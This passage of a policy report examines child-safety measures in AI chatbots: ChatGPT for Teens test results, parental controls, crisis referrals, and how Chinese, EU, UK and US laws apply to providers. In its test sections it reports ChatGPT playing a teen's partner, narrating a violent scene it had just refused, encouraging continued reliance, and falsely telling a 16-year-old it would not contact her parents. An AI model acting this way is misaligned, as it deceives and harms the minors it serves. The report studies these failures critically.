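The institute's testers had worse results. They registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. The software may need more than a week of use to identify a child, but a 13-year-old who opens an account with a false birth date would still have no teen protections during that week.

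Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes KORA, a 2026 benchmark covering 25 categories of risk. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. When the testers told the models that the user was a child of a particular age, every model improved, and scores rose by 26 points on average. The absolute scores are a poor guide to what a teenager sees today, because the benchmark tests models without the filters and settings that a finished product adds, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

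### What ChatGPT does differently for teenagers

The teen version of ChatGPT should refuse romantic, sexual and violent role-play, and take more care with gore, dangerous viral challenges and extreme dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI promises no advertisements in teen accounts, although the institute found no binding commitment to this in the company's legal documents.

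OpenAI also trains its models to treat minors differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra followed OpenAI's standards for teenagers better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so they can show progress between models but not how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

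The institute found the ban on explicit romance fairly reliable. ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. Questions that assumed a relationship sometimes got past the ban. When a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as her partner. It also broke its rule on violence. In one case, it refused to play a scene with a gun, then narrated the scene in the next sentence.

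OpenAI was less successful at stopping ChatGPT from sounding like a friend. The institute sent 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts registered as belonging to users aged 13 and 17, and most answers hardly changed after the launch. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned the importance of sleep. It told a teenager whose friends worried that she talked to it too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Several of these answers would probably be unlawful under New York's S9051B, which bans personal opinions and implied relationships in chats with minors.

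The institute detected no difference between the versions for 13- and 17-year-olds. China's guidelines for minors' mode, by comparison, put those two ages in separate bands.

Pupils can easily avoid ChatGPT's homework tools. Study mode is meant to guide them with questions and hints, and a reminder suggests it when a teenager seems to want a finished assignment. In the institute's 80 runs with Study mode off, the reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Even in Study mode, pupils often see a button labelled "Show me the answer".

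In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the testers saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject may never see one. If California's SB 243 covers ChatGPT, it requires a reminder every three hours for known minors.

### What parents can set

Parents have to link their account to their child's before they can change anything. Either of them can send the invitation, and either can end the link at any time, although the parent gets a message if the child does so. In OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the main settings are as follows:

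| Setting | Default | What a linked parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sensitive content | On | Turn it off; the child cannot |
| Use of chats to improve OpenAI's models | On | Opt out |
| Memory of earlier conversations | On, except in some regions | Turn it off |
| Voice and image generation | On | Turn either off |
| Study mode in new chats | Off | Turn it on, always or at set hours |
| Quiet hours | Off | Choose times when ChatGPT is unavailable |

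OpenAI set strict content defaults but left memory and model training on. A teenager whose parents never link an account can still opt out of training, but only if she knows the setting exists. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the launch results were available, Torney and Radesky doubted that parental controls help most families and wanted OpenAI to publish how many had linked accounts.

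Children can also get round the schedules. The institute's testers bypassed quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device. They left Study mode during parent-set hours just by deleting "@study" from the message box.

OpenAI doesn't let parents read their child's chats, but it may alert them to a serious risk of self-harm, signs of an eating disorder, or the closure of the child's account over violence. Trained staff review concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before OpenAI sends an alert. The alert describes the type of concern but includes no transcript.

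The institute tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Its testers played four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. OpenAI later said that alerts work only once the accounts have been linked for about three hours. That may explain some of the missing alerts, but some accounts had been linked for longer.

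Accounts that the testers used for weeks did slightly better. Two of them produced four alerts in total from 1,440 mental health prompts, 792 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis help. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious message and another arrived three days after. After the launch, both alerts came within an hour. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but two accounts are too few to show it, and the human review could also have stopped some alerts.

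ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although parental alerts were turned on. A teenager who believed this could disclose something and then learn that her parents had been alerted. If OpenAI keeps the alerts, it should at least stop ChatGPT from telling teenagers that it won't contact their parents.

### How ChatGPT answers a teenager in crisis

Most teenagers in distress will get only the chatbot's reply. The institute used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to send ChatGPT the same 201 prompts before and after the launch, then compared the answers. Three psychiatrists had chosen these prompts because each called for a referral to crisis help.

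| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

For suicide and self-harm alone, the share of answers with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though a suicidal teenager should get a hotline number every time. For depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%. Some of those missing referrals may matter little, because a depressed teenager is not always in immediate danger. The institute itself criticises ChatGPT for referring people too often in other cases, since it offered crisis help in response to 27 of 30 ordinary questions about ADHD.

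The reviewers thought much of the advice was sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to suggest a minimum number of calories to a girl who was restricting her food, and told her to see a paediatrician. The answers had become shorter but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

The launch also shows that discouraging long conversations can make crisis answers worse. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% contained any question. Fewer questions give a lonely teenager fewer reasons to keep typing, but asking "Are you safe right now?" can reveal an emergency. ChatGPT still ended many crisis answers with offers of further help that invited the teenager to keep chatting.

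The comparison cannot prove that ChatGPT for Teens caused these changes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second round of tests, and the institute acknowledges that a change of model could have affected the results. The institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available, and found that all four failed across mental health conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. In a January 2026 assessment, it criticised Grok's weak safeguards and poor identification of users under 18 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

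### Chatbots that exclude minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day at first and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories. The company also introduced age checks that combined its own software with outside services such as Persona.

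Under this policy, a 15-year-old cannot become attached to a character through months of private talk, and the company does not have to judge when a friendly reply becomes manipulative. But teenagers who already relied on a character had only a few weeks to adjust, and a teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult product.

Anthropic set a minimum age of 18 for its general-purpose chatbot, Claude, instead of building a version for teenagers. In late 2025 it said it was closing the accounts of users who stated in a chat that they were under 18, and developing software to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. The age limit also stops teenagers from using Claude for schoolwork such as algebra. Anthropic's models did best in KORA's child safety tests, with a median score of 75% against 55% for OpenAI's. Minors may therefore be losing access to some of the safer models, although a good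 benchmark score does not mean that a finished product is suitable for a 13-year-old.

### Minors' protections in Chinese chatbots

According to UNICEF China's case studies of January 2026, a parent or guardian must open a child's account on Ernie Bot, Baidu's general-purpose chatbot. Baidu asks for an age range or part of a birth date to find out whether the user is under 14 and therefore needs a guardian's consent. Baidu says it deletes this information after the check and collects no face data.

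The rule appears stricter than OpenAI's, which lets a 13-year-old sign up alone, but a child could pose as an adult because the age comes from what the user types. UNICEF China notes that nobody had yet evaluated how well Baidu's system works.

Baidu's own risk assessment found that Ernie's human-like style could lead children to depend on it emotionally or trust it too much. The company responded with age-appropriate filters, labels on AI-generated content and privacy protections. It also offers tutoring that guides pupils without giving them the answer. These measures address false or harmful content better than emotional dependence. The case study recommends a less human appearance, neutral language and regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person.

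It also suggests that Baidu consider a separate children's mode, with simpler conversations and a parent's permission required for advanced functions. OpenAI launched something similar seven months later, though without requiring that permission. The case studies rely heavily on what the companies chose to disclose, and only four of the 19 companies that responded to UNICEF's call completed the process. The case studies describe what Baidu built but give no failure rates.

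The case study of Tencent shows that a Chinese company can be much stricter about age when the law demands it. In its games, Tencent checks players' identities against police records and uses face recognition on suspected children playing under an adult's name. It bars children under eight from spending money, and limits those aged 8 to 12 to 50 yuan (about $7) per payment and 200 yuan a month. ChatGPT also looks for children using adult accounts, but users it flags as possible children can continue in the teen version.

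ByteDance ended user-made characters in Doubao on 15 July 2026, and existing ones stopped working. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that people could read their old chats during a transition period but could not recover them after 15 October. A 14-year-old who had confided in a character for a year would therefore have lost the character and, unless she had saved them, the chats.

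Companion apps have had to restrict minors more directly. MoMood's version for minors includes English practice and lessons in managing emotions. It offers far less than ChatGPT for Teens but is much harder to mistake for a friend. Chinese newspapers that tested youth modes found them easy to skip, but they described individual apps and conversations, so their findings cannot be compared with the American percentages.

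### Whether the laws or the lawsuits came first

American companies made their first large changes after lawsuits, before most chatbot laws had taken effect.

| Date | Legal event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies | OpenAI launches parental controls |
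| October 2025 | Senator Hawley introduces the GUARD Act | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| January 2026 | California's SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI introduces age estimation |
| July 2026 | China's 2026 Measures take effect | ByteDance and Alibaba remove user-made characters |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| September 2026 | Governor Newsom signs Adam's Law | |

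The changes followed the lawsuits, but the lawsuits may not have caused them, since politicians, regulators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time. Still, no American chatbot law required parental alerts when OpenAI introduced them, and the alerts address the kind of harm at issue in the Raine case. Break reminders and notices that the chatbot is an AI more closely match the first New York and California laws. Study mode was not a response to a chatbot law or the lawsuits, and it probably helps OpenAI sell the product to parents and teachers.

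Age estimation also had a commercial purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* links it to the planned "adult mode", which would let adults create sexual content. Regardless of how the courts ruled, OpenAI needed to identify minors before it could give adults more freedom.

In China the law came first. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules when they withdrew their characters. Their users were unhappy, which makes it less likely that the companies were responding to demand.

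The parental controls OpenAI announced in 2025 included alerts about self-harm. The company extended the alerts to violence in July 2026 and to eating disorders in September. All of these alerts concern acute danger, and parents still get none when a child gradually stops seeing her friends and talks to ChatGPT instead.

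## Offering one chatbot in several jurisdictions

Most child safety laws protect the users in a territory, wherever the provider has its offices. A San Francisco company that runs a companion app can therefore owe different duties to 15-year-olds in Milan, Los Angeles and Shanghai. The company's location still affects which authority handles a case and how easily that authority can collect a fine.

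### Which foreign companies the laws cover

| Law | When it covers a company based elsewhere |
|---|---|
| China's 2023 Measures | It offers generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| China's 2026 Measures | Lawyers disagree |
| UK Children's Code | It offers a service to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour there |
| UK Online Safety Act | It has many UK users, targets the UK or poses a material risk of significant harm to people there |
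| GDPR | It offers a service to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there |
| EU AI Act | It puts a chatbot on the EU market, or people in the EU use the output |
| EU Digital Services Act | It offers its service in the EU and has a substantial connection to it, such as many users |
| COPPA (US) | It directs its service to American children under 13 or knowingly collects their data |
| California's and New York's chatbot laws | It offers a chatbot to users in the state |

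Some of these laws also protect children abroad. A company established in Paris must follow the GDPR for a 15-year-old user in Brazil, and an American company must follow COPPA for a nine-year-old in Mexico.

Regulators may struggle to enforce a law against a foreign company even when the law clearly applies. A US state attorney general has to persuade an American court that the court has jurisdiction over the company, and then find assets to collect from. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, app stores or internet providers cut off a service that breaks the Online Safety Act.

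### Foreign chatbots in China and Chinese chatbots abroad

The 2026 Measures cover companion services offered to the public in mainland China, but do not specify where the provider must be based. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably do not extend to offshore providers, because the 2023 Measures expressly cover foreign companies and the 2026 Measures do not. 贾 and 龙, of the law firm Han Kun, read the same phrase more broadly in the December 2025 draft, noting that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies and could include services supplied from abroad.

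Article 22 of the final text supports Latham & Watkins. In City-Yuwa's translation, it requires a provider to send its safety assessment to the internet regulator of the province where the provider is located, and a company in San Francisco isn't located in any Chinese province. But the CAC could act against a foreign companion app even if Latham & Watkins is right. Such an app generates text, so the 2023 Measures cover it, and they let the CAC ask other agencies to block foreign services that break the rules.

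In practice, China's registration rules keep most foreign chatbots out. According to the Cyber Security Association's standard for minors, the provider of a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the local internet regulator before launch. A developer that calls an already filed model through its API needs only a simpler registration. The provider must also file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. App stores must check a companion app's filings before they list it.

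A foreign company would therefore usually need a Chinese subsidiary or partner, and probably a Chinese model. Latham & Watkins notes that it would also have to verify users' real identities under an earlier rule on synthetic media. 段 and colleagues list more rules on the way: a new system of ethics reviews for AI, and draft rules on digital humans, which could affect a companion with an animated face.

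A teenager in Shanghai who reaches an American companion chatbot through a virtual private network (VPN) gets none of the Chinese protections. The app will not switch to minors' mode when her phone does, and its provider has no contact details for her guardian.

China's companion rules don't protect minors abroad either. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft excluded products aimed at overseas users. The final version still covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. A Shanghai company may therefore offer a 15-year-old in London a virtual boyfriend that it must refuse to a 15-year-old at home. China's general data protection law covers foreigners' data if the company processes it inside China, so it may protect the London teenager's messages, but it doesn't stop the company from offering her the virtual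 boyfriend.

### Italy and Replika

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion app Replika, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. Luka then blocked its app and website there.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision in the case, found that Replika had no age checks at all, although Luka maintained that its mobile app already had an age gate. Luka said that Replika was only for adults, but the service asked new users for just a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block people who wrote that they were minors, and it could give them sexually explicit answers.

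In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to ask for a birth date on every registration page and stop rejected children from immediately trying again with another date. It also had to draw up a plan for keeping minors out, possibly with software that recognises them from their language. Luka replied in July that it had done all this and that anyone it turned away had to wait 24 hours before trying again.

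When the Garante tested Replika again before its 2025 decision, the checks still had large gaps:

- A child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app.
- A rejected child could get round the 24-hour wait by opening a private browser window and giving a different email address.
- The language check reacted only when users stated plainly that they were under 18, and then just asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

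The Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to fix the remaining faults. In May 2025 it also announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model. Luka has appealed, and no ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026.

The Garante could take the case only because Luka had no proven establishment in the EU. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, which leads cases that affect several member states. If a company has no EU establishment, every national authority can act in its own territory. Luka claimed to have staff in the Netherlands who helped make decisions about data, but it gave no company name or address there, and its terms described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante rejected the claim.

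The Garante then had to show that Luka offered Replika to people in Italy, because having a website that Italians can open is not enough. Regulators look for signs that a company means to serve a country, such as advertising there. The Garante's main evidence was Luka's statement that it had blocked access from Italy, which implied that Italians had been able to use Replika until then.

That is rather weak evidence that Luka intended to target Italy. The Garante criticised Luka for publishing its privacy policy only in English, but Luka could argue that this suggests it wasn't targeting Italy. A court might still side with the Garante, because Luka knew it had Italian users and kept serving them.

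The decision also helps explain what a company gains by excluding minors. The Garante dropped its allegation about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not have to arrange consent for them. But it still punished Luka for not keeping minors off Replika.

Italy's action against Replika also influenced Chinese thinking. Geopolitechs reports that Li Qiangzhi, of a state research academy, cited it when he explained why China needed rules for companion chatbots.

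### Italy, DeepSeek and OpenAI

On 28 January 2025, two years after the Replika block, the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek about its data practices. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release, called the reply wholly insufficient.

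According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), existing DeepSeek users could still log in on the website, so the Garante had no doubt that DeepSeek offered its service in Italy. It also found that DeepSeek had no EU representative and had not explained its legal grounds for using data. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) had argued that Italy could act because DeepSeek had no EU establishment, the same reasoning as in the Replika case.

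None of these findings concerned minors, so the case is a precedent for the GDPR's reach but not for child safety. It also shows that a company that removes its app from a country's stores has not left that country if its website is still available there.

DeepSeek later adapted its service to Italian law, less than a year after saying that it was not in the Italian market. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had objected that users got too little warning about false answers. It closed its investigation in December 2025 after accepting DeepSeek's commitments, according to the intellectual property and advertising law blog GALA. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), DeepSeek must show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window.

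OpenAI fared better because it had opened an Irish company. Ireland's authority recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment in February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian proceedings began. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches, including having no system for checking ChatGPT users' ages. Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before Ireland's recognition, but the court held that the Garante should have handed the unfinished case to Ireland.

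The court annulled the fine because the wrong authority had decided the case, not because OpenAI's age checks were good enough. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website, according to a notice on the page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), so the dispute may not be over. An Irish or Dutch office is a fairly cheap way for a provider to avoid separate cases in Rome, Paris and Berlin, if the office is real, but it means that a regulator in another country takes the lead in cases involving children in Italy.

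### MiniMax's two apps

The Chinese company MiniMax offers a companion app called Xingye in China and a version called Talkie abroad. The two brought in over a third of its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 and had 20 million monthly users, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, Forkast reports. Its earlier companion app, Glow, disappeared from Chinese app stores in 2023, according to Sixth Tone.

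Nobody appears to have published a test that puts the same questions to both apps. The law alone already requires MiniMax to treat a 15-year-old very differently in each:

| Subject | Xingye in China | Talkie abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Must ask for her age and a guardian or emergency contact, and try to recognise minors who lie | From January 2027, California and New York require age checks unless every user gets the protections for minors; Britain and the EU have no general duty to check identities |
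| Relationships | No virtual partner or relative | No virtual partner or friend in New York from January; reasonable measures against romance in California from July; no specific ban in Britain or the EU |
| Minors' mode | Required, with time limits available and an overview for guardians | No law requires one by that name, though California requires time limits and parental controls from July |

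MiniMax also helped write the Cyber Security Association's standard for minors, but the standard covers only services for the public in mainland China. Its recommendations therefore do not apply to the services MiniMax offers to minors in other countries.

MiniMax could choose to do so anyway, and more cheaply than a company starting from nothing, because it already has to build tools in China that identify minors and block romantic role-play. It would have to retest them in English and other languages, since teenagers elsewhere write differently from those in China. The main obstacle is probably that Talkie could lose teenage users to a rival companion app that still offers romantic role-play.

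### Three ways to serve several markets

A provider that wants to operate in all these places can give everyone the strictest version, build a version for each region, or exclude minors.

| Option | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest version everywhere | One product to build and test | Users lose lawful functions, and some rules conflict |
| A version for each region | Can follow each law closely | The provider must know where users are as well as how old they are |
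| No minors | Little need for parental tools | Depends entirely on good age checks |

A single version of the chatbot works well for much of the conversation itself. In every country, it can refuse romantic role-play with minors, say clearly that it is an AI, give a local crisis number and stop when the user wants to leave. No law discussed here requires a company to offer minors romantic role-play, so refusing it everywhere breaks none of these laws.

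Other rules are less suitable for use worldwide. If a company applied New York's ban on personal opinions everywhere, its chatbot would be less useful to pupils in London, even though no British law requires such a ban.

Building a version for each region avoids this, but the provider then needs to know where each user is. It can usually tell the country from the internet address, the app store or the payment card. It does not need precise location tracking, which should be off by default under the UK Children's Code. A VPN can disguise the internet address, and people also travel. If a girl from New York spends a week in London, the provider could keep applying the New York rules to her account alongside the British ones, so that the trip does not give her access to a virtual boyfriend that the New York rules block.

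Regional versions can also change abruptly. Chinese users had ten days' notice before their custom characters disappeared in July 2026, according to Just Security. A provider that prepares earlier for a new law could give lonely teenagers more time to save their chats and find other company.

Excluding minors takes more than a line in the terms of service, as the Replika case shows, though it still looks like the simplest option, especially for a small companion app. California also requires a provider that excludes minors to check ages. In China, Article 14 requires every companion provider to set up a minors' mode and makes no clear exception for apps meant only for adults.

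A provider that excludes minors also has little reason to build protections for the children who get in anyway, and a large general-purpose chatbot would lose many pupils who use it for homework. The provider of such a chatbot would probably do best to build a shared set of protections and add regional settings.

### Where one design cannot satisfy every law

**Identity.** A mandatory identity card check would satisfy China's user verification rules but break New York's law, which requires an option that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. An anonymous proof of age would not satisfy China's rules.

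In Britain and the EU, the principle of data minimisation would make it hard to justify collecting every user's legal name. But a company can't use that principle as a reason to skip age checks. The Garante found that Luka had broken it by not checking ages, because the company then collected data from children its service was supposed to exclude.

Chinese law requires contacting a suicidal child's guardian or emergency contact, which conflicts with the exception for dangerous parents that California will apply from July 2027. A company that always called a parent would break Californian law in some cases, but it would break Chinese law if it never contacted anyone. Asking all users for a relative's phone number would not solve this, because a European regulator could object that very few of them will ever need it.

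**Records.** California requires providers to keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years, while China lets users delete their chats. The GDPR generally lets people have their data erased, with exceptions for legal duties under EU or national law. A duty under Californian law does not qualify, so a provider cannot rely on it to keep the messages of a child in Paris. The provider therefore needs different deletion settings for users in different jurisdictions.

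**Political content.** A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings in Beijing breaks no child safety law in London or Los Angeles. A provider could therefore lawfully offer the Chinese version everywhere, but could not offer the London version in China. Using the Chinese version everywhere would give pupils around the world a worse history tutor.

Filtering political answers only for users in China would limit the harm to users elsewhere. But a model trained on data chosen to meet China's political requirements may give slanted answers even with the filter off. The safest solution is a separate model for China, which is expensive.

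Sharing a model between regions is also risky because providers train on users' chats. Geopolitechs notes that nearly all Chinese consumer AI products train on users' data unless the users opt out. If a provider mixed those chats with unlawfully obtained ones from New York, a court there could order it to destroy the resulting model, and users in every other market would lose it too.

### When someone else runs the model

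DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A start-up in Milan could put one on its own server and build a companion app for teenagers around it. DeepSeek would never see the teenagers' messages, and the Garante's order covers only data processing by the two DeepSeek companies, so the order would not stop the start-up.

The start-up would be responsible for the companion chatbot under nearly all the laws described here. It decides how to use the data, so the GDPR applies to it. It offers the chatbot under its own name, so it must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If it offered the chatbot in California, it would have to meet the duties towards minors that state law imposes.

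Downloading the model gives the start-up only part of what it needs to meet those duties. The model may have been trained to refuse sexual role-play with children or to avoid certain political topics, and the downloaded copy keeps that behaviour. The download does not include age checks, parental alerts, time limits or crisis contacts, because these belong to the service around the model. Further training by the start-up can also remove the refusals, deliberately or by accident.

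If the model had a dangerous fault, DeepSeek could publish a better version but could not recall copies already downloaded. A developer that sells access to its model through an API has more control, because it can cut off a customer whose app harms children.

Chinese law has not settled how to divide responsibility in such cases. The Cyber Security Association's standard treats a company that supplies AI through a programming interface as a service provider, but does not mention one that only publishes a model. Dong and Wang propose separate duties for direct providers, which run the companion, and indirect ones. Separate duties make sense for minors, because only the company that runs the app can contact a guardian, while the model's developer can better test how the model talks to children in general.

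If a 15-year-old runs the model on her own laptop, there is no provider, so nobody has to check her age, end the session or notice that she is in danger. Her parents can restrict what she installs, but only if they know such models exist. Running a capable model at home takes some skill and a good computer, so few children are likely to do it for now.

### Minors' chats across borders

A provider with users in several countries may want to store all its chat logs in one place, but data laws restrict this, and minors' logs are among the hardest to move.

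With some exceptions, a company that sends sensitive information about 10,000 or more people out of China in a year needs a government security assessment. For smaller amounts, it generally needs a standard contract or a certification. Minors' companion chats contain a lot of sensitive information, so a successful app could reach the 10,000-person threshold quickly. The 2026 Measures also limit sharing chats with third parties, and those limits could well apply to sharing with a foreign parent company.

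The GDPR allows transfers of data out of the EU if the data will keep a similar level of protection. These rules may not apply to a company with no European office. Luka stored users' data on Amazon's servers in the United States, but told the Garante that this involved no transfer from the EU because it collected the data directly from users. The Garante agreed, and criticised Luka's privacy policy for suggesting otherwise. If Luka had a Dutch subsidiary that collected the chats and sent them to San Francisco, the transfer rules would apply. So although an EU office can simplify a provider's dealings with regulators, it can also complicate its data storage.

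A company that collects data directly from users must still follow the GDPR's other rules. DeepSeek stored its users' data in China, and the Garante treated this as a breach of the duty to keep data secure. In the United States, a Justice Department rule has since April 2025 restricted when American companies can give Chinese companies access to large collections of sensitive data, including health data about more than 10,000 people. An American companion app with many depressed teenagers among its users could reach that number.

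Keeping each region's logs on local servers solves much of the problem of cross-border data transfer, but only if staff elsewhere cannot open them. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because employees in China had remote access to European users' data without sufficient guarantees of protection. The same issue could arise when a chatbot flags a suicidal message for human review. If a girl in Paris sends one at 3 a.m., letting a reviewer on the day shift in Shanghai read it may be an unlawful transfer, so the provider may need night staff in Europe.
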